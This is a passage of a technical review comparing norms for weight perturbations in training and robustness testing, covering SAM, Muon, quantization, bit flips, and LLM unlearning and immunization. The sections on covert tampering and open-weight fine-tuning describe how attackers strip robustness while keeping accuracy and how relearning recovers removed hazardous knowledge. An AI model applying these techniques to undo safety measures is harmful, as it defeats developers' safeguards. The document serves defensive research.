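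In the control, giving each layer its own $L_2$ budget made the ResNet slightly worse than using a single $L_2$ budget for the whole network, with either optimiser. Separate layer budgets alone therefore don't explain the gain with Muon, which depends on the spectral norm within each layer.

Changing the norm usually also changes how a method divides the budget between layers. Ordinary SAM gives each block of layers a radius proportional to the length of its gradient on the current batch. In *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Huang, Deng and Pang (2026) instead make the radius proportional to a running average of the squared length. With a budget of 0.1 and steady gradient lengths of 3, 1 and 1, this changes the radii from 0.090, 0.030 and 0.030 to 0.099, 0.011 and 0.011. The $L_2$ ball and the total budget stay the same, but more of the perturbation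 goes to blocks whose gradients have been large for some time. Huang, Deng and Pang report better generalization than with ordinary SAM. Giving every layer an equal budget spreads the perturbation more evenly, and this lowered accuracy in the control experiment.

The best spectral perturbation is surprisingly small. ViT-Small has about 50 weight matrices with 384 singular values each, so at the radius that worked best with Muon, 0.001, the perturbation has a total $L_2$ length of about 0.14. The best $L_2$ perturbation has a length of 0.7. To first order, the spectral perturbation can raise the loss only about a fifth as much, yet the network trained with it had lower accuracy on its training images, 89.84% against 90.68%, and higher accuracy on the validation images. How much a perturbation raises the loss at each step is evidently a poor predictor of how strongly it discourages memorisation.

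Zhong and colleagues do not claim to know why the spectral norm and Muon work well together. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, they measured how evenly the singular values were spread in the weights and in the network's internal signals. Muon kept both more evenly spread, which may let a network tolerate a spectral perturbation without losing capacity. But the spectral norm's advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where spectral and $L_2$ perturbations reached nearly the same best accuracy with Muon.

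Other tests of the ImageNet models gave similar rankings. Models trained with spectral perturbations and Muon had the highest accuracy on a relabelled version of the validation set. They also came first on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but by a margin within the variation between seeds.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search hyperparameters exhaustively and that some diagnostic results come from single runs. They trained each method for the same number of epochs, although the spectral perturbation takes extra computation at each step. They also tested only image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the result holds for language models, where Muon is most widely used.

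### Architecture, optimiser or tuning

Architecture alone cannot explain which norm works best. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest using $L_2$ for ResNets and $L_\infty$ for transformers, but Müller and colleagues' results contradict this. When they perturbed all weights, relative $L_2$ beat relative $L_\infty$ for both vision transformers on both CIFAR datasets. For their ResNet-like models on CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ did better in four of six comparisons. The studies differ in their tasks and in whether they use fixed or relative budgets, so each result may be right for its own setting.

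The optimiser is a more interesting possible explanation for which norm works best. Zhang and colleagues trained their ResNets with SGD and their Transformers with Adam, so the effects of architecture and optimiser cannot be separated in their data. SGD moves along the gradient, which is the steepest direction under $L_2$. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which makes the steps more equal in size and closer to an $L_\infty$ step. If perturbations work best when their norm matches the optimiser's, $L_2$ should work best with SGD, $L_\infty$ with Adam and the spectral norm with Muon. The findings of Zhang and colleagues and of Zhong and colleagues match this prediction.

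The main evidence against this explanation comes from the vision transformers that Müller and colleagues trained, which used AdamW and did better with $L_2$. But $L_2$ may have done better because a relative $L_2$ budget concentrates the perturbation on the normalization layers. When Müller and colleagues perturbed only those layers, $L_2$ was still three points better for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, but $L_\infty$ was slightly better for the same model on CIFAR-10. Training the same network with SGD and with Adam, using fixed $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets for each optimizer, would test the explanation directly.

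Unequal tuning could also produce differences of a few tenths of a point. For CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues chose each radius on ResNet-56 and reused it for the larger ResNet-like models. Most of the $L_\infty$ radii they tried were a factor of five apart, while the $L_2$ radii were a factor of about two apart, so the $L_\infty$ versions were more likely to end up with a poor radius. This seems to explain why, with stronger image augmentation, ResNet-56 scored 74.89% under relative $L_\infty$ with all weights perturbed, less than the 75.26% it reached with no perturbation.

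In the spectral study, the imbalance in tuning favoured the new method. For the transformer, the search covered 24 combinations of two radii for the spectral perturbation but only four radii for the $L_2$ one. Zhong and colleagues also selected settings on the same validation set that they used for the final results, which favours the method with more settings. Still, tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gain with Muon, because the spectral perturbation had a grid of the same size with AdamW and did not give the best result. On ResNet-50, the layerwise $L_2$ control had a larger grid than the spectral perturbation and finished behind ordinary SAM.

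A global $L_2$ budget is a reasonable default for training a classifier today, and the spectral norm is worth trying with Muon. Restricting the perturbation to the normalization layers is also easy to try. Whether to perturb at all usually matters more than which norm to use. On ViT-Small, every perturbation added at least 4.4 points of accuracy, while switching norms under the same optimiser changed accuracy by less than half a point.

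### Better accuracy does not mean flatter weights

These comparisons rank norms mainly by accuracy on clean data with unperturbed weights. Müller and colleagues also measured resistance to weight changes, and found that the most accurate norm did not make the network most resistant. The table shows results for their WideResNets on CIFAR-100. Apart from the first row, the values are the largest rise in loss that a multi-step attack found within each budget.

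| Measure | No perturbation in training | Fixed $L_2$ | Relative $L_\infty$ | Fixed $L_2$, normalization only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Fixed $L_2$ budget, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Relative $L_2$ budget, 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Fixed $L_\infty$ budget, 0.00001 | 0.149 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.144 |
| Relative $L_\infty$ budget, 0.004 | 0.537 | 0.262 | 0.255 | 0.600 |

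The most accurate network, in the last column, was about as fragile under both $L_\infty$ budgets as the network trained without perturbations. Ordinary SAM roughly halved the damage under three of the four budgets. Under the fourth, a fixed $L_2$ budget, its average damage was higher than that of the network trained without perturbations, even though SAM trains against this kind of budget. The increase may be due to chance, because results varied widely among the SAM networks, but there was no sign of the expected improvement.

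The middle two columns give some support to matching the training norm to the threat. The network trained with $L_2$ perturbations did better under both $L_2$ budgets, and the one trained with $L_\infty$ did better under both $L_\infty$ budgets. Only the gap under the relative $L_2$ budget is large. The attacker in these measurements could also choose a different weight change for every batch of 128 images, whereas a real attacker must use one change for all inputs.

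Zhong and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the spectral norm. On CIFAR-100, they compared networks with the same gap between training and validation accuracy. Those trained with spectral perturbations were almost always sharper than those trained with $L_2$ perturbations, even when they measured spectral sharpness. Larger training radii generally made each kind of network flatter, as intended, but flatness did not identify the network that generalised best.

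A network can also resist input changes better than another while resisting weight changes less well. Müller and colleagues attacked the test images with $L_2$ changes of size 0.1. Accuracy under attack was 18.1% for the WideResNet trained without weight perturbations, 28.1% for the one trained with ordinary SAM, and 31.3% for the one trained with perturbed normalization layers. Yet the weights of this last network were more fragile than those of the ordinary SAM network under all four budgets in the table.

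The choice of norm can matter far more for resistance to a known kind of weight change than for clean accuracy. Alizadeh and colleagues' $L_1$ gradient penalty beat the $L_2$ penalty by 22 points after 4-bit rounding, a much larger gap than those between norms in clean accuracy. The gap appeared only because they tested the networks with rounding, the change the networks were meant to withstand.

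## Matching the norm to real sources of weight change

Rounding, hardware faults, tampering and fine-tuning can each produce only certain changes to a network's weights. A norm suits one of these processes if its ball contains the changes that the process can make and few others. If the ball leaves out some of those changes, a network can pass a robustness test and still fail in use, while including many changes that never happen makes the test harsher than necessary.

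| Source of change | Weights affected | Size of each change | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer bits | nearly all | at most half a rounding step | fixed $L_\infty$, with a radius for each layer |
| Analog hardware noise | all | random, often a few per cent of the weight | average damage from relative noise |
| Memory bit flip | one or a few | anything from tiny to enormous | $L_0$ count |
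| Covert tampering | the attacker's choice | the attacker's choice | any norm, plus a condition on accuracy |
| Fine-tuning | up to all | grows with learning rate and steps | no exact match |

### Rounding to fewer bits

Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.35 and an engineer rounds the layer to 4 bits. A common scheme uses 15 evenly spaced values, from −0.35 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, so a weight of 0.112 becomes 0.10. No weight moves by more than 0.025, so every possible rounding error lies in an $L_\infty$ ball of that radius. With 8 bits there are 255 values, and the radius falls to 0.0014.

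An elementwise relative budget would be a poor fit for rounding, which can change a small weight by 100% of its size. The rounding step depends on the largest weight in the layer, so each layer needs its own radius.

An $L_2$ budget fits even worse. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the rounding errors in a ResNet-18 were spread evenly between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the rounding step. For $k$ weights, the $L_2$ norm of the error is then close to $\delta\sqrt{k/12}$. If the layer in the example has a million weights, this norm is 14.4. An $L_2$ ball of that radius would also let an attacker change a single weight by 14.4, which is 41 times the largest weight in the layer.

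Even the $L_\infty$ ball is pessimistic about rounding, because the direction in which rounding moves a weight depends on where the weight lies between two permitted values, not on the gradient. If the slopes in this layer follow a Gaussian distribution, the worst change in the ball has about 1,400 times the first-order effect of a typical rounding error. An engineer who knows how a model will be rounded can round it and measure the accuracy, so the ball is more useful when the precision is still unknown. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a phone that switches to a 4-bit model when its battery runs low.

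They compared their gradient penalties with training that simulates one kind of rounding. The table shows their small image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with activations always rounded to 4 bits.

| Training | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 78.8% | 11.5% |
| $L_2$ gradient penalty | 86.6% | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| $L_1$ gradient penalty | 89.7% | 89.8% | 86.0% |
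| Simulated 8-bit weights | 91.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| Simulated 4-bit weights | – | – | 89.8% |

Training for the precision used at test time gave the best result, but the network trained for 8 bits collapsed at 4 bits. The $L_1$ penalty, which comes from the $L_\infty$ ball, did fairly well at all three precisions.

The theory does not fully explain why the $L_1$ penalty beat the $L_2$ penalty. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that the gradient's $L_2$ norm would have to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ to give the same guarantee, which is hard to achieve. But that guarantee concerns the worst change in the ball. For rounding errors that behave like random noise, the typical first-order effect depends on the gradient's $L_2$ norm, so one would expect the $L_2$ penalty to do at least as well. Perhaps the $L_1$ penalty also lowers the curvature along many weights. With the $L_1$ penalty,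 one pass through ImageNet took 4 hours 45 minutes instead of 33 minutes, so Alizadeh and colleagues used it only near the end of training or as a fine-tuning step.

Developers sometimes train a language model to forget dangerous or private material, which is called unlearning. Rounding the weights is one way the forgotten knowledge can come back, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). A likely reason is that unlearning moves many weights by less than a rounding step. For example, if a weight was 0.112 before unlearning and 0.108 afterwards, both values round to 0.1.

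### Noise in analog hardware

Some experimental chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The stored value is never exactly the intended one, and it drifts over time. The error is random and often larger for larger weights. A simple model gives weight $w_i$ a Gaussian error with standard deviation $s|w_i|$.

No norm ball contains every Gaussian error, but a large enough ball contains nearly all of them. Among a million weights, the largest relative error is usually about $5s$, so if $s$ is 3%, a relative $L_\infty$ budget of 15% is about right to contain the noise. The worst change in that ball moves every weight by 15% in the most harmful direction. The noise itself moves about half of the weights by less than 2%, and its directions are random.

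The average rise in loss is a better measure. The slope term averages out to zero, which leaves approximately

$$\tfrac12 s^2\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii},$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight $i$. This is an average-case sharpness with a relative budget, much like the measure that Cheng and colleagues used to predict generalization. Real cells may also have some error that remains when the weight is zero. The constant that Kwon and colleagues add to each weight's size would allow for it, if one set that constant by measuring the chip.

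The formula assumes that errors in different cells are independent. If a temperature change shifts many cells together, their effects can add up, and the formula will then be too optimistic.

### Memory bit flips

The standard 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a power of two, and 23 bits for the digits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.02.

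| Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit bit | about 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Highest exponent bit | $6.8\times10^{36}$ | $6.8\times10^{36}$ |

Only one weight changes in each row, so the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms of the change all equal the number in the last column. No useful budget under any of these norms includes the bottom row. An $L_\infty$ budget that included it would also let every other weight change by $10^{36}$. An $L_0$ budget of one weight includes all five rows and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

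Limiting only the number of changed weights still allows too much, because a single bit flip can change a 32-bit weight to only 32 other values. A network with $n$ weights therefore has exactly $32n$ possible single flips. Gradients are a poor guide to which flip does the most harm, since we can infer almost nothing about the loss when a weight is $10^{36}$ from the slope of the loss when that weight is 0.02.

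The threat from bit flips depends heavily on the number format. Many language models use a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but only seven bits for the digits, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit. Integer weights are much safer because they have no exponent. If the layer from the rounding example uses 8-bit integers, no flip can move a weight by more than about 0.35, and an $L_0$ limit combined with an $L_\infty$ limit describes the threat well. But integer formats also store a scale factor for each layer or block of weights. A flip in a scale factor changes every weight that uses it, so the $L_0$ count can be far larger than the number of flipped bits.

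Measurements on language models from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the number of changed weights is the right quantity to bound. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* reports that one well-chosen bit flip can be catastrophic, and Subramanian and colleagues show, by setting super weights to zero, that the change need not be enormous. Most random flips do far less damage, because only the highest exponent bit can turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults. Clipping every weight to its layer's normal range also helps, because it puts an $L_\infty$ limit on changes that would otherwise be unlimited.

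### Covert tampering

A ruined network is easy to notice. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, study tampering that leaves a network accurate on ordinary images but strips away its resistance to adversarial ones. They set three conditions for success: the new weights are close to the old ones, accuracy is almost unchanged, and robustness is much lower. Let $\gamma_1$ be the new accuracy divided by the old, and $\gamma_2$ the new robustness divided by the old. The score of an attack is

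$$\min(\gamma_1,1)\,\big(1-\min(\gamma_2,1)\big),$$

which is 1 if the attack destroys all robustness at no cost in accuracy. An attack fails if accuracy drops below 90% of its original value.

Yu and colleagues used a relative $L_\infty$ budget to test two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

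| Network | Change to the weights | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | none | 80% | 45% | 0 |
| VGG19 | 10%, random | 78% | 34% | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 2%, adversarial | 78% | 38% | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 10%, adversarial | 77% | 8% | 0.79 |
| ResNet-56 | none | 83% | 49% | 0 |
| ResNet-56 | 10%, random | 81% | 45.5% | 0.06 |
| ResNet-56 | 2%, adversarial | 84% | 39% | 0.20 |
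| ResNet-56 | 10%, adversarial | 87% | 1% | 0.98 |

ResNet-56 became more accurate as it lost its robustness, so a customer who checked only its accuracy would have seen an improvement. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, and the tampering may have raised it by partly undoing that training.

Without a bound on the norm, an attacker could get a nearly perfect score by swapping in an ordinarily trained network, which would have higher accuracy and almost no robustness. The norm measures how close a robust network is to a fragile one that looks just as good. For these two networks, changing each weight by at most 10% is enough to reach such a fragile network.

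Narrower attacks need an even smaller budget. With a 2% budget, Yu and colleagues cut VGG19's accuracy on one chosen class to 11%, while accuracy on the other classes was still 77%. In another test, they targeted one image at a time, again with a 2% budget. All 100 previously robust images became vulnerable, though the network still classified them all correctly.

Another version, based on the $L_0$ count, exchanges pairs of weights within a matrix. The matrix keeps the same values, so its average, largest entry and length don't change. Exchanging weights in 20 matrices of ResNet-56 left the network with 78% accuracy and 18% robust accuracy. Exchanging weights in 30 matrices lowered robust accuracy to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy to 72%, which fails the 90% condition.

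Yu and colleagues prove that such weights exist within any $L_\infty$ distance if the network is wide or deep enough and meets some other conditions. For wide networks, they add a matrix $D$ to the first layer such that $Dx=0$ for every normal image $x$, so accuracy cannot change. On a slightly altered image $x+d$, $D$ shifts the layer's output by $Dd$. The entries of $D$ can be tiny because a wide layer adds up many small effects. The proof requires directions at right angles to all normal images. Yu and colleagues consider this condition clearly satisfied for CIFAR-10, but even a low-dimensional set of images can leave no such direction if it is curved.

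The experiments support the depth result better than the width result. Adding 32 layers to VGG19 raised the score at a 4% budget from 0.32 to 0.53. Making the network 2.5 times as wide left the score at 0.30.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, including on harmful material. An attacker who does this has no reason to keep the change small. The practical limits are the amount of data, the number of training steps and often the rank of the change. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves each weight matrix fixed and trains a low-rank change to add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the number of entries in the matrix. The resulting change can still affect every entry, so an $L_0$ count does not capture the restriction on rank. Limiting the rank,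 like limiting the $L_0$ count, does not limit the size of the change.

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small sample of the forgotten material. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use an $L_2$ ball as a stand-in for this attack. Let $F$ be a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, and $R$ the loss on material it should remember. They minimise

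$$\max_{\|a\|_2\le\rho}F(w+a)+\lambda R(w),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This is SAM applied to forgetting. The worst $a$ points in the direction in which the knowledge returns fastest.

The main test used Zephyr-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The score is the share of wrong answers. Guessing among four options would give 0.75, so a score near 0.75 means the model has forgotten the material. The baseline is negative preference optimization (NPO), a standard unlearning method.

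| Method | Before the attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with random perturbations | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

SAM helped in every case, and worst-case perturbations helped more than random ones. In the last two columns, the SAM model held up much better against 20 examples repeated three times than against 60 different ones. A distance limit does not capture this difference. Both attacks process 60 examples in total, so they take about the same number of steps and could move the weights about equally far.

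SAM also helped against attacks that Fan and colleagues had not trained against. It reduced the return of forgotten knowledge when they fine-tuned on news, school mathematics or film reviews, and it protected the model from adversarial prompts, which do not change the weights. It did little for RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three of the model's 32 layers. After relearning from 20 examples, the RMU model scored 0.42 with SAM and 0.39 without. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, since the attacker can change all the layers.

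They used a radius $\rho$ of 0.01. In a separate test, they made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then relearn them. After relearning, its score for reciting the text was 67.5 without SAM, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. Their results show complete forgetting before the relearning attack at every radius, although they write that the largest radius prevented effective forgetting. The largest radius did hurt the model on material it should have kept, where its score fell from 35.5 at a radius of 0.01 to 23.9 at 0.1.

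These radii are much smaller than the distance fine-tuning covers. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, 2026) ran relearning attacks on the same model with a learning rate of 0.00001 and four examples per step. If they used AdamW, as in their other experiments, the first full-sized step moves nearly every weight by about 0.00001. Over seven billion weights, that is an $L_2$ distance of about 0.84, or 84 times the radius of 0.01. Sixty examples take 15 steps, which could move the weights a total $L_2$ distance of up to 13, although no single weight would move by much more than 0.00015.

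So relearning probably leaves the $L_2$ ball in its first step, which means that robustness within the ball cannot explain how SAM hinders the attack. SAM presumably helps by flattening the loss around the attack's starting point, with some of that flatness extending far beyond the ball. $L_\infty$ would be a more natural norm for describing this attack, because AdamW limits how far each weight can move in a step.

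Nguyen and colleagues study model immunization, which aims to make a released model hard to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour. During training, they take a step of fixed $L_2$ length in the direction that lowers the loss on harmful examples fastest, and penalise the model for how much that loss falls. A second part of the method makes the curvature of the harmful loss very uneven, which tends to slow gradient descent. In a test where 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of harmful answers afterwards was 23.9% without the defence, 20.1% with only the curvature part, 10.4% with only the $L_2$ part and 3.7% with both. The method also beat NPO in the 60-example relearning attack, scoring 0.64 against 0.37.

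Their results for attackers with more resources are less encouraging. They fine-tuned an immunized Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone, varying the learning rate and the number of epochs separately. The table combines both sets of results, ordered by the product of learning rate and epochs.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Product, relative to the first row | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 1 | 1.0% |
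| 0.00001 | 10 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 4 | 27.5% |
| 0.00005 | 5 | 5 | 34.3% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 10 | 47.9% |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 10 | 50.2% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 20 | 52.5% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 100 | 54.5% |

The share of harmful answers rises steadily with the product and then levels off, and the two attacks with the same product do about the same damage. With AdamW, the product roughly limits how far each trained parameter can move. Distance therefore seems a good guide to the damage when the attacker's data stay the same, though it could not explain the effect of more varied data in the relearning tests. Most of these results come from single runs, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with two more random seeds and got 24.6% both times. They conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

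*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly reports that some unlearning methods made relearning take more steps, but only at small learning rates. None of the methods tested stopped an attacker who tried a wide enough range of learning rates. A model can also appear to resist relearning because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model, some of which recovered little of the forgotten knowledge because their general abilities had already collapsed.

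*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the $L_2$ distance between the original model and the unlearned one is not enough to predict resistance, because it measures the size of the update but not which weights it changes. On this view, a robust update concentrates on weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoids those that matter for everything else. The distance is still an upper limit on the radius of any guarantee against $L_2$ changes, because the original model still has the knowledge.

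That ceiling is a problem for methods that aim for the smallest possible change. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, tried three ways to make a model safer with a minimal intervention. The first two keep the change within a norm ball. One makes refusals more likely, and the other makes harmful output less likely for the worst prompt. The third looks for the change with the smallest $L_2$ norm that keeps a layer's output at least a set distance from the internal representations of forbidden concepts. For a single concept, the solution is a rank-one matrix of the same form as Evans and Tanner's smallest change that alters an output.

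Only the third version helped much. It cut the success rate of adversarial prompts on a standard benchmark from 11% to 0% for a Llama model and from 30% to 5.9% for a Mistral model. It was less effective for unlearning. The models' perplexity on forbidden words rose by 8% to 59%, so the words became less likely, but the models could still readily produce them. A small weight change is attractive because it should disturb little else in the model, but if the weights are published, an attacker also needs only a small change to undo it.

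### Following the threat or using a generic norm

Choosing the norm to fit the threat matters because a test covers only changes inside its ball. A network that withstands every $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.025 is safe from the 4-bit rounding in the earlier example. It may still fail if one weight of 0.1 changes sign, because that weight moves by 0.2.

Defenders of generic norms reply that nobody can list every future threat, so a defence should cover as many changes as possible. Alizadeh and colleagues make a version of this argument for $L_\infty$. They call robustness to $L_\infty$ changes the most stringent kind because the $L_\infty$ ball contains every other $L_p$ ball of the same radius. But the comparison relies on equal radii, and an $L_2$ guarantee of 0.025 is almost useless for a million weights when their rounding errors alone have an $L_2$ norm of 14.4.

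The experiments support the reply better than this argument does. The $L_1$ gradient penalty worked at several precisions, while training for one precision failed at another. The $L_2$ ball of Fan and colleagues helped against unrelated fine-tuning data and adversarial prompts, neither of which it was meant to represent. Protection can evidently extend beyond the ball used in training. But none of these tests included large changes to a few weights, and there is little reason to expect training against small, widely spread changes to help with those.

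A generic norm is therefore easier to justify in training, where one can judge it by its results, than in a test or a guarantee. When the threat is unknown, several tests that allow very different sets of changes are more informative than one test with a large radius. An $L_2$ ball of radius 14.4 contains the rounding errors in the example, but it also lets an attacker set any single weight to zero. A network with a super weight in that layer would fail the test, even if it worked well after rounding.

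## How the choice of norm affects comparisons between defences

Researchers usually compare defences against weight perturbations by attacking each defended network and ranking the networks by remaining accuracy. A developer trains a defence against changes within one norm ball, but a tester may use a different norm, budget or attack. If changing one of these can reverse the order of two defences, a ranking from a single test holds only for the norm, budget and attack used in it.

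The choice of norm can change which of two networks looks more robust, even at tiny budgets. Suppose network A's loss has the gradient $(3,0,0,0)$ and network B's has the gradient $(1,1,1,1)$. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.1, the worst change raises A's loss by 0.3 and B's by 0.2, so B looks more robust. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the rises are 0.3 and 0.4, so A looks more robust. No rule for matching the two budgets removes this reversal, because changing either budget scales the rise in loss by the same factor for both networks.

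By the same reasoning, changing only the budget cannot reverse the ranking of defences while the loss is roughly linear. Curvature in the loss or a difference in accuracy before the attack can reverse it, and both effects are large at the budgets used in published tests.

### A gain that nearly vanishes under a stronger attack

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained their defended ResNet-101 against single-step $L_2$ attacks of radius 0.1. The table compares the defended network's accuracy with that of the ordinary network.

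| Attack | $L_2$ budget | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% | 96.3% | 1.8 |
| Single-step | 0.1 | 82.8% | 94.5% | 11.7 |
| Single-step | 0.2 | 49.7% | 88.2% | 38.5 |
| Single-step | 0.5 | 19.7% | 41.7% | 22.0 |
| Multi-step | 0.02 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 2.0 |
| Multi-step | 0.05 | 89.8% | 95.1% | 5.3 |
| Multi-step | 0.1 | 55.1% | 55.3% | 0.2 |

At a budget of 0.1, the defence gains 11.7 points against the single-step attack and 0.2 against the multi-step one. The single-step test nearly repeats the attack used in training, so a good score on it is expected. Training against one gradient step can make that step less harmful while leaving worse changes nearby. Researchers who study attacks on inputs call a similar problem gradient masking.

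Measuring the defence by how much more budget the attacker needs gives a different result again. Interpolating between the tested budgets, we estimate that a single-step attack needs a budget of about 0.12 to bring the undefended network down to 75% accuracy and about 0.29 for the defended one, 2.3 times as much. A multi-step attack needs 0.071 and 0.075, only 6% more for the defended network. The defended network keeps more of its accuracy at a budget of 0.05, but its accuracy then falls faster as the budget increases.

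### Protection against other kinds of change

Zhang and colleagues trained their object detector against $L_2$ changes of up to 0.02, and their German–English translation model against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.0006. They then tested both against other kinds of changes. The table gives one budget per test, with the score before and after adding the defence.

| Test | Detector (trained with $L_2$) | Translation (trained with $L_\infty$) |
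|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.9 → 75.8 | 35.32 → 35.88 |
| Multi-step $L_2$ | 0.2: 61.9 → 62.9 | 0.3: 19.13 → 33.71 |
| Multi-step $L_\infty$ | 0.0001: 43.6 → 64.8 | 0.0005: 24.89 → 31.61 |
| Multi-step, 100 weights | 0.0008: 0.0 → 66.8 | 0.01: 1.64 → 28.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.002: 9.9 → 74.9 | 0.02: 32.09 → 33.97 |
| Rounding | 5 bits: 55.5 → 65.8 | 6 bits: 34.12 → 35.13 |

The detector gained least under $L_2$, the norm it trained with. It gained one point under that attack, about the same as with no attack, but 21 points under $L_\infty$ and 65 under noise. Perhaps the training reduced the damage from small changes to many weights but left a few directions in which the loss rises very steeply, and an $L_2$ attack finds those directions. The test budget was also ten times the training radius.

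The translation model gained more under $L_2$ than under $L_\infty$ at these budgets, even though it was trained with $L_\infty$. This comparison is sensitive to the budget, because the $L_2$ gain falls from 14.6 to 7.8 when the budget rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

Across all four tasks, the defended models did at least as well as the undefended ones in almost every test. The choice of norm therefore has little effect on whether this defence is better than none, but it greatly changes how much the defence helps.

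### The order of three defences

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with their own versions of SAM and AWP, using a multi-step $L_\infty$ attack and rounding. They call SAM by the name of Sun and colleagues' training method, but their version uses only the loss at the perturbed weights, which makes it SAM. The table shows about half of their tests, with the best score in each row in bold.

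| Task and test | Undefended | SAM | AWP | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.00001 | 94.3 | **96.0** | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 84.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 | **92.5** |
| Detection, $L_\infty$ 0.00005 | 72.3 | **74.9** | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Detection, $L_\infty$ 0.0001 | 43.6 | 63.8 | **67.0** | 64.8 |
| Detection, 5 bits | 55.5 | 54.5 | 58.8 | **65.8** |
| English–Vietnamese, $L_\infty$ 0.0004 | 29.84 | 30.20 | 30.38 | **30.48** |
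| English–Vietnamese, $L_\infty$ 0.0005 | 6.66 | 27.93 | **28.68** | 28.59 |
| German–English, $L_\infty$ 0.0005 | 24.89 | 30.10 | 30.04 | **31.63** |
| German–English, 6 bits | 34.12 | 35.07 | 34.93 | **35.13** |

In the full set of results, Zhang and colleagues' method came first in all eight rounding tests. One of those wins includes an obvious misprint, a score of 37.09 after rounding for a model that scores 31.09 without it. Of the eight attack tests, their method won three outright and tied for first in one, while SAM and AWP won two each. Many of these leads are only a few tenths of a point and come from single tests, so some of the reversals are probably noise.

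The detection results are harder to dismiss. AWP led by 2.2 points under the $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.0001 and trailed by 7.0 after rounding to 5 bits. SAM gained 20 points under the same attack but did slightly worse than no defence after rounding. Both tests limit the change to each weight separately, but the limits differ greatly in size. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.35, 5-bit rounding can move a weight by up to 0.012, more than a hundred times the attack's budget.

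AWP's lead might also depend on the attack. On the detector with Zhang and colleagues' own defence, a single-step attack with the same budget left a score of 58.7, compared with 64.8 for the multi-step attack in the table. On the undefended detector, the multi-step attack was stronger, leaving 43.6 compared with 52.0 for the single-step attack. If we take the more damaging attack on each model, the defence's gain falls from 21 points to 15. Zhang and colleagues give no single-step scores for SAM or AWP, so the order of the three defences could change if each were scored under the attack that damages it most.

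Their clearest reversal came from changing which weights they attacked, with the norm unchanged. They trained one English–Vietnamese model with perturbations of the whole network and another with perturbations of only the last decoder layer. They then attacked 100 weights under an $L_\infty$ limit, choosing them either from the whole network or from that last layer.

| Defended part | No attack | 100 weights anywhere, 0.002 | 100 weights in the last layer, 0.01 |
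|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.64 | 16.54 | 0.98 |
| Whole network | 31.09 | 30.71 | 17.36 |
| Last decoder layer | 31.24 | 12.34 | 30.01 |

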